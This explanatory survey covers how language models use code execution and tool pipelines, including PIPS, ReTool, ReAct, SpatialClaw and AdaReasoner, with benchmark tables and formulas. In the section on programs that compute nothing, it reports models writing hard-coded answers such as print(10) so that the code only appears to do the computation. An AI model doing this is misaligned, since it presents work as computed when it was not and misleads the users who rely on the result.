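Two papers introduced this use of code in November 2022. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reported that Codex with a Python interpreter beat PaLM-540B, a much larger model using chain of thought, by 15 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found an average gain of about 12% over chain of thought on five sets of word problems and three sets of financial questions.

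These gains could have come from writing in code, which may help a model organize its work, or from running the code in an interpreter. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works through it in prose instead of running it. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task.

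| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.2% |
| Writing code and simulating it in prose | 17.4% |
| Writing the same code and running it in Python | 48.8% |

Code that nobody ran was worth almost nothing. Let $C$ stand for the cases in which running the program gives the right answer. If the model's simulation is wrong in a share $e$ of those cases, and right in a share $r$ of the others, the advantage of execution is

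$$P(C)\,e-P(\text{not } C)\,r$$

The models often made mistakes when simulating a correct program (the first term, 33.1 points) and seldom reached the right answer from a faulty one (the second term, 1.6 points).

The gap was smaller for a newer model, GPT-5.4, which scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code on a subset of 350 problems. Tong and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but they counted only 138 of its executed programs and 330 of its prose answers, so its scores are hard to compare.

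### Programs that compute nothing

A model can also solve the bakery problem in prose and then write `print(10)`, so that the interpreter only prints an answer the model has already worked out. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for algorithmic tasks under Program of Thoughts had hard-coded answers. A further 11.5% returned the wrong type of value, and 6.3% had syntax errors.

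One example uses a CLEVR picture and asks how many large things are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. In its code comments, the model judged that two large objects were in front of the cyan object and one was behind the brown ball. It then assigned 2 and 1 to two variables and added them. The program returned 3, but the right answer was 1.

### Per-Instance Program Synthesis

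Stein and colleagues designed Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS) to prevent such programs. It writes a new program for each problem and separates reading the problem from calculating the answer:

$$y=P(c(x))$$

Here $x$ is the raw problem, which may include an image. The function $c$ is a language model that turns it into structured data, $P$ is a program that takes those data as input, and $y$ is the answer. For the bakery, $c(x)$ could be

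`{"trays": 18, "rolls_per_tray": 24, "morning_share": [5, 8], "afternoon": 97, "bag_size": 6}`

and $P$ would calculate with these values. NS-VQA made a similar division in 2018, but its object list had a fixed format and its vision networks needed labelled images. In PIPS, the language model invents a suitable format for each problem.

The model then revises its work in a loop:

1. It extracts the data and writes a first program.
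2. An evaluator, made up of a language model and a Python interpreter, checks the program and the data.
3. If the evaluator finds a fault, the model corrects the data, the program or both, with all earlier versions and criticisms in its prompt.
4. The loop stops when a program passes or the permitted number of revisions runs out. In that case, PIPS uses the last program.

The evaluator has no examples of correct answers to test against, so its eight checks concern the general form of a program. It checks whether the program uses the extracted data, avoids returning an empty value, returns its answer in the expected format, and leaves out example calls. It also checks whether a simpler program would do, whether the program has bugs, whether the extracted data contain mistakes, and whether the output is plausible.

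On Big Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult tasks, each part of the design raised Gemini's score. A program without separate input data scored 4.3%. Extracting the data first raised this to 12.9%, and adding the loop raised it to 18.3%. Adding a test that chooses between code and prose raised it to 20.8%.

Programs that pass the checks can still be wrong. The PIPS program for the CLEVR question returns the right answer, 1, by counting large objects whose x coordinate lies between those of the brown ball and the cyan object. But the question is about depth, and another of the published programs uses the x coordinate for both "behind" and "to the right of". The first program apparently confuses depth with horizontal position, so its right answer may be luck.

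Fixing a hard-coded answer also helped less than fixing other faults. On BBEH's algorithmic tasks, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on questions where PIPS replaced a hard-coded answer, compared with 20.0 points where it fixed a syntax error and 16.8 where it fixed a wrong return type. A model that hard-codes its answer has often already worked it out correctly in prose. But hard-coding was so common that the 1,138 fixes added about 59 correct answers, while the 200 syntax fixes added about 40.

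### Ten scores for choosing code or prose

Before PIPS attempts a problem, it has the model estimate ten probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_{10}$. Five cover whether the problem suits code: whether simple code can express the solution, whether a first attempt will run, whether a systematic search will work, whether variables can represent the situation, and whether rules or data can capture the background knowledge. Four are the probabilities that code will do better than prose at avoiding invented steps, doing arithmetic, handling special cases, and replacing intuition with a reliable procedure. The tenth is the overall probability that code will be the more reliable choice.

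A logistic classifier combines the scores into a probability that code is the better choice:

$$P(\text{code})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1p_1+\cdots+w_{10}p_{10})}}$$

Stein and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions to determine its weights. For o4-mini and other models trained to reason at length, the test includes ten more scores about their reasoning abilities.

On about a quarter of the questions, the choice affected whether the answer was right. On those, Gemini's test chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Using the tenth score alone requires no training and worked almost as well for Gemini and o4-mini, but it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's overall score from 30.5% to 25.9%, below the 29.7% it reached with Program of Thoughts.

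### Results on 30 benchmarks

The full comparison covers BBEH, CLEVR, one task with images of leaves, one about family relationships and four levels of competition mathematics. Stein and colleagues report harmonic means, which give the most weight to the tasks with the lowest scores. For two tasks with accuracies of 90% and 10%, the harmonic mean is 18%, while the ordinary average is 50%. The table also shows ordinary averages in brackets, calculated from their scores for each task.

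| Model | Chain of thought | Program of Thoughts | PIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.7% (30.9%) | 11.5% (29.2%) | 20.1% (34.1%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.1% (36.1%) | 29.7% (38.8%) | 30.5% (40.0%) |
| o4-mini | 30.4% (48.6%) | 34.0% (48.1%) | 39.7% (53.3%) |

PIPS improved on Program of Thoughts by about five points in arithmetic mean accuracy for both Gemini and o4-mini. Gemini's harmonic mean nearly doubled, largely because accuracy rose on a few tasks where it had been very low. On a task about the properties of objects, for example, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 16.3%.

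GPT-4.1-mini gained only 0.8 points by the harmonic mean, but its accuracy on some tasks changed much more. It rose from 17.5% to 50.6% on a bracket-matching task. On calculations with dates and times, it fell from 70.6% to 46.3%, although nearly all the PIPS programs for that task did real computation. In the tests with Gemini, PIPS also cost three to four times as much per question as either alternative.

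### Which problems gain from execution

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested chain of thought on 20 datasets with 14 models and reported large gains mainly on mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, answering directly was almost as accurate as using chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Where chain of thought helped, much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps, which a symbolic solver did better.

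The results for PIPS are similar. Stein and colleagues used a language model to classify questions by whether a non-trivial program could solve them. On the mostly algorithmic tasks, PIPS raised o4-mini's harmonic mean from 38.9% with Program of Thoughts to 54.8%. On the other tasks, which included recognizing sarcasm and recommending films, the scores were 29.1% and 29.2%. Gemini did best on these other tasks with plain chain of thought (19.9%) and worst when PIPS always had to write a program (15.1%). CLEVR was also in this less algorithmic group because the classifier rated only 15.5% of its questions as algorithmic, even though a program generates every CLEVR question.

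Executing code doesn't always help with algorithmic problems either. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7% on six tasks, including route planning and integer programming, for which Python had an optimization library. But on ten other tasks, no method solved any problems. Across the experiment, 70% of the failures with executed code were wrong answers, and the rest were crashes, syntax errors and timeouts.

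The boundary may also move as models learn to use code for more purposes. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) extends the approach to tasks involving language and creativity, and reports that ordinary models with code execution can beat models trained to reason in prose.

### Training models to run code while they reason

Access to an interpreter doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned when to use it. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B-Thinking to use Python on five sets of competition mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 65.0% without the interpreter, a difference within the margin of error.

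In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach this skill. They first replaced hand calculations in existing prose solutions with code and its output, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the results. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Whenever the model finished a block of code, generation paused while an isolated interpreter ran it. The output or error message was added to the text, and the model continued, often with more code.

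The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, with no separate reward for writing code that ran. Training used PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can change the model. The weight updates excluded the interpreter's output because the model had not written that text.

AIME, a US competition for secondary-school students, served as the test.

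| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | – |
| Worked examples with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning, prose only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning, with interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version with the interpreter needed 400 training steps, while the prose version had more than 1,000. By the end of training, about 98% of responses contained code, and the average response had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model also learned to repair code after an error message, which the worked examples had not explicitly taught.

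Alternating between prose and code allows the mistakes in the bakery problem. Hwang and colleagues point out that a model may make an arithmetic error in prose and copy the wrong number into its next program, where the interpreter can't detect it. A model may also solve the whole problem in prose and run code only to confirm the solution. Their system, THINC, writes one short plan and then only code, basing each new block on the output of earlier ones.

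A 4-billion-parameter THINC model averaged 78.1% on the five sets of problems. ASTER, which alternates prose and code and started from the same model, averaged 73.8%, but the margins of error overlap. THINC recovered better from failures, and still solved about two-thirds of the problems when its first three blocks of code all produced errors.

The final answer appeared in the interpreter's output in 99.2% of THINC's attempts, compared with 88.4% for ReTool. This doesn't prove that the code computed the answer, since a program that only ran `print(10)` would also count if the answer were 10. THINC's reasoning also still includes prose. The prompt used to create its training examples asks for reasoning in code comments and tells the model to copy earlier results by hand because each block starts in a fresh Python process.

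### Why execution extends what a model can solve

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a proof that an interpreter gives a model access to solutions that it would otherwise almost never produce. Suppose a solution contains the output of a function that returns $m$ random-looking bits. A model with the tool can call the function, and a model without it can only guess. If the two are otherwise identical, their probabilities of writing the complete solution $s$ satisfy

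$$q_{\text{text}}(s)=p_{\text{tool}}(s)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

For 20 bits, the model is about a million times less likely to succeed without the tool. The proof assumes a function that nobody can calculate by hand, so it describes most mathematics poorly.

Their argument about length applies more widely. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write whether it checks ten million numbers or a billion. In prose, the model has to write something for every number, so the work for a large enough problem exceeds any fixed limit on response length.

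One problem in Lin and Xu's experiments is to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. The model used geometry to turn the question into an equation, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs. The program could not have found the equation, and testing every pair in prose would have taken far too long.

The model with the interpreter was given 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems, to measure what it could solve at all. It solved 82.0% at least once, and a prose-only model solved 68.4%. The gain was about 9 points even on the problems that depended least on computation. However, the model with the interpreter had gone through reinforcement learning, while the prose-only model was apparently the original Qwen3-8B, so the figures combine the effects of the tool and the training. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated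 Reasoning* (2025), another study of reinforcement learning with an interpreter, also reports that running code extends the range of problems a model can solve.

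## Tool pipelines and when the plan can change

In a tool pipeline, a language model chooses external tools, such as vision models, search engines, code interpreters or other language models, and decides their order. Who chooses the tools matters, and so does whether the choice can depend on what earlier tools returned. A model can choose freely among hundreds of tools and still fix the full sequence before any of them has run.

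Write $q$ for the request, $a_t$ for the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ for its output. A planner that fixes everything first computes

$$(a_1,\ldots,a_T)=\pi(q)$$

while a system that works in a loop computes each call from everything that has happened so far:

$$a_t=\pi(q,\,a_1,o_1,\,\ldots,\,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$$

### Planning everything first

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connects ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. ChatGPT turns the user's request into a list of tasks and picks a model for each. The system runs the models, and ChatGPT writes a reply from their outputs. The site hosts too many models to describe in one prompt, so HuggingGPT shows ChatGPT only the most downloaded models of the right type.

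One published request is "read the image example.jpg for me", about a picture of an invoice number. ChatGPT planned two tasks:

| Task | Type | Depends on | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | image to text | nothing | example.jpg | INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305 |
| 1 | text to speech | task 0 | output of task 0 | an audio file |

ChatGPT wrote the plan before the invoice number was known, so it used a placeholder as the input of task 1. HuggingGPT replaced the placeholder with the real text once task 0 had finished. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

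The plan stays the same even if the outputs conflict. For a picture of a tiger, the image classifier returned "tiger", while the captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. The question-answering model ranked "sitting" above "laying down". ChatGPT replied that the picture showed a tiger lying down. This was a sensible reading of the evidence, but ChatGPT could no longer call another model to check it.

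Planning was also hard for the language models of the time. On 46 requests that experts had annotated, GPT-4 planned correctly 41% of the time when the tasks formed a simple sequence and 58% when they formed a branching graph. GPT-3.5 did so 18% and 21% of the time. Shen and colleagues defend planning only once, at the start, arguing that a loop needs many more calls to the language model and may never finish, though they concede that neither approach is clearly better.

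Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, reduced the plan to a list of names chosen from 13 modules, several of which are themselves prompts to a language model. The plan contains no inputs. Each module $M^t$ receives the current version of the question, $x^{t-1}$, and a store of earlier results, $c^{t-1}$, and produces an output:

$$y^t=M^t(x^{t-1};\,c^{t-1})$$

Later modules can therefore use what earlier ones found, but the list can't change. A question from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, illustrates this drawback. The task is to choose the better description of Death Valley: dry, thin soil and many types of organisms, or little rain and only a few types of organisms.

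| Module | Output |
|---|---|
| `Query_Generator` | "Characteristics of Death Valley ecosystem" |
| `Bing_Search` | a passage for visitors about canyons, climate and frontier life |
| `Solution_Generator` | deserts support only a few types of organisms, so the second statement |
| `Answer_Generator` | the second statement |

The first answer is correct. The passage contained nothing about how many species live there, so the next module used a common belief about deserts instead. A second search might have helped, but Chameleon cannot re-plan, which Lu and colleagues list among its limitations.

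Although Chameleon has 13 modules, its GPT-4 planner wrote only 11 different sequences across ScienceQA, with an average of 3.4 modules. Choosing among them still raised accuracy to 86.5%, from 84.0% for GPT-4 reasoning in prose. On TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables, Chameleon scored 98.8%, compared with 96.9% for GPT-4 writing a program for each problem.

### Acting, observing and acting again

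*ReAct* (2022) put the language model in a loop. The model has a set of actions $A$, such as searching for a term, and ReAct enlarges it to

$$\hat A=A\cup\mathcal L$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the set of all text. Writing down a thought thus becomes an action too. It changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context and can affect the next step. On the Death Valley question, a model in such a loop could note that the passage didn't mention species and search again with a narrower query.

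Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MM-REACT*, applied the loop to images. The version of ChatGPT they used accepted only text, so a file name stands in for each image. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), to call a vision model, ChatGPT writes an agreed watchword followed by a request, such as "Assistant, what objects are there in the image?" Ordinary code searches the reply for the watchword, extracts the tool's name and the file path, and runs the tool. The result returns to ChatGPT as text, with positions written as coordinates. ChatGPT can then change its plan, but only in response to what a vision model has described in text.

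In CodeAct, the system described in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), each action is a piece of Python code. The interpreter returns the output or an error message, and the model then writes the next piece. One piece can call a tool repeatedly in a loop and pass the results to another tool, which would otherwise take several actions. For most of the models tested, CodeAct's performance was comparable to or better than that of actions written as text or JSON (a standard format for structured data). It raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

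The benefit of a loop may not come from the written thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied ReAct's prompts on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The models' success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. The experiments concern the thoughts, so they don't show how much the models gained from receiving the results of their actions.

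### One question through three action interfaces

An action interface is the form in which a model calls its tools. Three forms are common:

- With one complete program, as in ViperGPT, the model writes all the code before anything runs.
- With structured calls, the model names one tool at a time and fills in its inputs, usually in JSON, and receives the result before making the next call.
- With code cells, as in PyVision, the model writes its code one piece at a time. The session keeps its variables, so later cells can use earlier results.

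In an invented example, the input is a photograph of a living room and the question "Is the lamp or the plant closer to the sofa?" The lamp stands 0.3 metres beyond one end of the long sofa, and the plant is 0.8 metres in front of the sofa's middle. A mirror on the far wall shows the lamp's reflection. The tools can outline an object from a description and estimate every pixel's position in three dimensions.

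As one complete program, with simplified function names, the solution might be:

```
def gap(a, b):
    return KDTree(a).query(b)[0].min()

scene = reconstruct(photo)
sofa  = points(scene, segment(photo, "sofa")[0])
lamp  = points(scene, segment(photo, "lamp")[0])
plant = points(scene, segment(photo, "plant")[0])
answer("lamp" if gap(sofa, lamp) < gap(sofa, plant) else "plant")
```

The function `gap` uses the right measure, the distance between the nearest points of two objects. But `segment` returns two lamps. If the first is the reflection, which appears to be about four metres away, the program answers "plant". The model could have written a check for mirrors, but it would have had to do so before any output suggested that one was needed.

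With structured calls, the model can respond to the unexpected second lamp:

```
{"tool": "segment_by_text", "args": {"image": "photo", "prompt": "lamp"}}
{"tool": "segment_by_box",  "args": {"image": "photo", "box": [410, 120, 470, 260]}}
{"tool": "centre_distance", "args": {"a": "sofa_mask", "b": "lamp_mask"}}
```

After the first call returns two outlines, the model draws a box around the real lamp and outlines it again. It then needs a distance, but the available tool measures from centre to centre. The sofa is 2.2 metres long and 0.8 metres deep, so its centre is 1.4 metres from the lamp and 1.2 metres from the plant. The answer is again "plant". The model cannot calculate the shortest gap unless the developers supplied a tool for it.

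With code cells, it can do both:

```
# cell 1
scene = reconstruct(photo)
lamps = segment(photo, "lamp")
show(outline(photo, lamps))
```

The picture with both outlines goes back to the model, which then writes:

```
# cell 2
lamp  = points(scene, lamps[1])
sofa  = points(scene, segment(photo, "sofa")[0])
plant = points(scene, segment(photo, "plant")[0])
print(KDTree(sofa).query(lamp)[0].min(),
      KDTree(sofa).query(plant)[0].min())
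```

The output is 0.3 and 0.8, so the lamp is closer.

### SpatialClaw's kernel and loop

*SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such differences matter in practice. Its system uses code cells, and for each question it starts a Python kernel, a process that keeps its variables from one cell to the next. The kernel already contains the images or video frames, the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, and two vision models. SAM3 outlines objects, and Depth Anything 3 estimates depth and camera position. The function `show` places a picture in the model's context for the next step, and another function sends a question to a separate session of the same VLM.

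Each question goes through a loop:

1. A planner writes an outline of the analysis. It receives the question and the descriptions of the tools, but not the images.
2. The main VLM receives the outline, the question, the images and the record so far. It writes down its purpose and reasoning, then one cell of code.
3. A checker rejects unsafe code, such as attempts to use the network, and the kernel runs the rest.
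4. The VLM receives the printed output, a summary of new variables and any pictures it asked for. If the code failed, it receives a shortened error message.
5. The loop repeats until the VLM submits an answer in the right format, with a limit of 30 steps.

SpatialClaw attaches frame numbers to the outlines and position maps it uses from a video, and raises an error when code combines two whose frame numbers don't match. Python would normally allow this, because an outline from frame 12 and a position map from frame 40 have the same dimensions, and the code can then produce a plausible but meaningless number.

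### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of the interface, Cho and colleagues gave the same VLM, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, the same tools in all three forms and tested it on 20 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and video understanding. The table gives the average score and some individual scores. Without tools, the VLM averaged 53.4.

| Test | One complete program | Structured calls | Code cells |
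|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 55.2 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| MindCube (several views of a scene) | 57.5 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| MMSI (several images) | 42.3 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| SPBench (single images) | 58.2 | 60.5 | 68.4 |
| VSTI-Bench (video) | 64.2 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Omni3D (single images) | 48.2 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| VSI-Bench-U (video) | 47.8 | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| BLINK (general spatial questions) | 73.9 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
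| CV-Bench (general video questions) | 71.3 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Code cells did best on average and on 16 of the 20 benchmarks. The paper says they did best on all 20, but its results table shows structured calls ahead on the last four. The largest gains came on questions about camera motion, multiple viewpoints and relative direction, where the system has to carry measurements from one image to another.

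Structured calls beat complete programs by only 1.5 points on average, and lost to them on five benchmarks. Being able to respond to results therefore helped about as much here as being able to write any calculation.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The version that wrote one complete program also lacked the planner, so its 4.7-point deficit doesn't measure the effect of the loop alone. When its program failed to produce an answer, the VLM answered directly from the images, which moved its score closer to the score without tools. The structured version could make only one call per step and couldn't use expressions as inputs. An interface that allowed several calls at once or offered a richer set of tools might have done better.

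Cho and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to explain the cases that code cells got right and structured calls got wrong. It attributed more than half of them to combining several tool calls in one piece of code, 19.5% to loops and conditions, and another 28.3% to factors unrelated to the interface. The researchers did not examine the cases that structured calls got right and code cells got wrong, so the analysis does not show whether code also causes errors.

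### Removing the ready-made functions

SpatialClaw also supplies utility functions for common operations, such as measuring the angle between two directions or the overlap between two outlines. In a test on 15 benchmarks with a smaller version of Gemma 4, Cho and colleagues removed these functions but kept the vision models and scientific libraries.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.9 |
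| Without utility functions | 56.4 |
| Without SAM3 and Depth Anything 3 | 51.4 |

Removing the utilities lowered the score by only half a point, because the model wrote the same calculations itself. It also used different calculations for different questions, although its prompt contained no rules for particular benchmarks. For distances it mostly used nearest-neighbour searches and vector lengths, and for directions it used dot products.

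Removing the vision models lowered the score by 5.5 points, leaving the system only 2.7 points above the VLM without tools. The vision models therefore contributed about twice as much as the interface in this test, which makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that its gains come mainly from the interface and not the range of tools.

### Training a model to choose tools

SpatialClaw's VLM needed no special training, but access to tools doesn't help every model. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several models 18 visual tools. GPT-5 improved, while the open Qwen3-VL-Thinking models often did worse with the tools than without them. On 300 cases that GPT-5 had solved with tools, 59% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors involved skipping a tool it needed, and 31% came from being misled by a tool's output. Fewer than 2% were formatting mistakes,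 so the model could evidently write a call but often misjudged when to make one or how far to trust the result. The largest Qwen model made fewer errors, but most of them came from misleading outputs.

*AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, January 2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to make these decisions. The tasks included finding a safe path across a frozen lake, choosing the missing piece of a picture and answering questions about screenshots of web pages. The models make one structured call per turn, to tools that locate objects, read text, crop an image or draw a path on it.

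Training starts with worked examples. For each task, the researchers designed a good sequence of tool calls by hand. In the picture puzzle, one tool finds the black gap and another inserts a candidate piece. If the piece doesn't fit, the model tries the next one. A program ran the real tools to fill in the outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasoning between steps. Some examples include a wrong attempt followed by a correction. In others, a tool fails and the model relies on its own reasoning instead.

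Reinforcement learning follows. The reward for an attempt is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(\lambda_{\text{tool}}R_{\text{tool}}+\lambda_{\text{acc}}R_{\text{acc}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if every turn has the right format and 0 otherwise, and a 0 cancels the whole reward. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 4 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool calls, each worth up to 4 points: one for a proper call, one for naming a tool that exists, one for the right parameter names and one for the right values. A proper call to an existing tool with three correctly named parameters, only two of which have the right values, scores $3\tfrac{2}{3}$.

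A correct answer earns the full reward whether or not the model used tools, so the model has no reason to make needless calls. After a wrong answer, good tool calls still earn partial credit. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares several attempts at the same question:

$$A^i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_N)}$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and the model makes four attempts. One is correct and receives a reward of 8, two are wrong but have flawless tool calls and receive 4 each, and one has a malformed turn and receives 0. Their advantages $A^i$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the malformed one less likely, and the other two have no effect.

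To test whether a model could learn to select a new tool, Song and colleagues left A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, out of the worked examples and introduced it during reinforcement learning. On path-finding questions, the 7-billion-parameter model came to use A\* more than once per question. When it only had to check whether a given path was safe, where A\* is useless, its calls to A\* fell almost to zero. The model scored 96.3% on finding paths and 99.2% on checking them.

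The results were less reliable when A\* first appeared at inference. The score for finding paths rose from 44.8% to 62.3%, but the score for checking them fell from 94.2% to 80.0%, because the model had not learned when to avoid A\* and kept calling it when it didn't help. The tool's description was still enough for the model to call A\*, and 94.5% of its calls ran successfully.

Song and colleagues also tried to stop models from relying on tool names. During training they replaced names with random strings, so `GetWeather` might become `Func_X7a2`, and had Gemini reword the descriptions. They tested with entirely new names and descriptions. When the worked examples covered only the picture puzzle, a model trained without this randomization scored 28.0% on the frozen lake, and one trained with it scored 78.9%. The paper calls the frozen lake an unseen task, but it was missing only from the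 worked examples, and reinforcement learning included questions about it.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, even if one call was excellent and the next pointless. Li and colleagues add a comparison between individual steps. Their method groups steps from different attempts at the same question if the tools returned the same or nearly the same output, and compares the rewards that eventually followed. The advantage of a step is

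$$A_t=A_E+\omega A_S$$

where $A_E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, $A_S$ that of the step within its group, and $\omega$ the weight given to the step.

### Tool composition in commercial products

Commercial developers adopted similar arrangements in 2025. In April, OpenAI announced that its o3 and o4-mini models could crop, zoom and rotate a user's image while reasoning, then continue reasoning from the altered image. This is the same loop of acting and observing, with the image operations built into the product.

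With structured calls, token use grows with the number of tools. The prompt includes descriptions of all the tools, and every result passes through the model, even if the model only copies it into the next call. Anthropic proposed a remedy in *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Under the proposal, tools appear as files of code, which the model opens only when it needs them. In one illustrative example from the document, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

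The same month, Anthropic introduced programmatic tool calling, in which its model Claude writes a Python script that calls many tools and returns only the final result. Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

These savings come from keeping intermediate results out of the model's context, so the plan is again fixed while each script runs. This is harmless when a script adds up thousands of expense records. But a script that measured the distance from the sofa to the lamp could still pick the reflection, and the model would receive only the wrong answer.

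## What counts as generating a module during inference

In the living-room example, the complete program defined a function called `gap` and ran it twice, once for the lamp and once for the plant. The supplied tools didn't include `gap`, so the model had to write it for one question about one photograph. It wrote the function before any code ran, which shows that a system can make new modules even if it can't change its plan. Papers differ on whether such code is a new tool, mostly because they count different things.

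### Four things that can be new

| What may be new | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | the same `find` and `shift` modules, connected in a different order |
| Program text | a loop through the drinks in a picture that calls supplied functions |
| Module definition | a function such as `gap`, which other lines can call |
| Trained weights | a detector whose numbers have changed through training |

Andreas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their system "assembles a network on the fly". Only the network's layout is new, since the modules and their weights come from training. They also suggested that users of an image database could skip the parser and connect the trained modules themselves, with queries such as `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))`, which would work only because the modules exist before any question arrives.

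Generating new weights is the rarest of the four. FiLM comes close because it computes new multipliers and offsets for each question, but the network that computes them stays the same.

### A working test

A module is generated during inference if a model writes its definition after deployment and other steps can call it.

The second condition separates a module from code written for a single use. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a tool as a function and excludes arbitrary snippets of code, because a program can apply a function to new data. For example, `plus_one` can add 1 to any number, whereas the line `7 + 1` always gives 8.

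*Generate, Transform, Answer* (2023) uses a looser definition. In its work on tables of data, a tool is any short program that transforms one input $x$:

$$\text{Tool}(x)=\text{Exec}[x,\,C(x)]$$

Here $C(x)$ is the code that a model writes for input $x$, and Exec runs it. By this definition, every ViperGPT program is a new tool.

Papers use the word "dynamic" in different ways, so it doesn't reliably show whether a system generates modules during inference. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, calls agents dynamic if their list of tools can change during a session. One of them, Codex CLI, rebuilds its list before every request to the model, in case the user has connected a new tool. But somebody has usually already written that tool. Similarly, the A\* path-finder that Song and colleagues introduced at inference was new to AdaReasoner, but AdaReasoner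 did not write it. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) uses "offline-dynamic" for Dynamic-SAGE, a video system whose library of model-written tools is complete before inference begins.

### Hard cases

ViperGPT is the hardest case to classify. Surís and colleagues have Codex write a function, `execute_command(image)`, which the system compiles and runs. The function is new and callable, but only the executor calls it, so no other step can use it. The functions it calls, such as `find` and `llm_query`, already existed. A typical ViperGPT program is therefore new code but not a generated module.

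Codex can write any Python, however, including helper functions. One published program sorts the cars in a picture from left to right using `key=lambda car: car.horizontal_center`. Codex wrote this lambda, a small function without a name, and the sorting routine calls it, so it meets the literal terms of the test. But it only looks up a number that the API already provides, which is hardly a step of the task. How much a function must do to count as a module is a matter of judgment. The problem doesn't arise in VisProg, because its programs consist of calls to its 20 modules and can't define functions.

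Recursive programs are easier to classify. Ge and colleagues give the example of a picture in which mirrors contain smaller versions of the scene. To find a man in a hat at the third level, the program first uses `recursive_query` to find the largest mirror, then again to search inside that mirror for the man at the second level. `recursive_query` is a fixed part of the API, but the function that the language model writes for each call is new, has its own return type and handles a different step. Each function passes the test, even though it may run only once. The language model also used return types that weren't in its examples, such as a list of image pieces. Pretrained models still analyze the images, because the recursion ends in calls to them.

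A model can also write functions after reading a batch of test questions but before answering any. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) says the earlier system VADAR works this way. These functions count as generated during inference, since the questions are new input to a finished system and later programs can call the functions. But the model writes them from the wording of the questions alone, so they can't respond to anything unexpected in a picture. If the model instead writes its functions from training examples, as in *GENOME* (2023), they don't count, because they exist before deployment.

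### Why papers classify ViperGPT differently

Zhao and colleagues compare PyVision with ten earlier systems and credit only PyVision with "dynamic tool generation". The other ten include neural module networks, VisProg, ViperGPT and Visual Sketchpad, a 2024 system that writes code to draw on images. But *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the previous month, classes VisProg, ViperGPT and Visual Sketchpad as systems that create operations by writing code. It distinguishes these from systems that select operations from a fixed set of tools.

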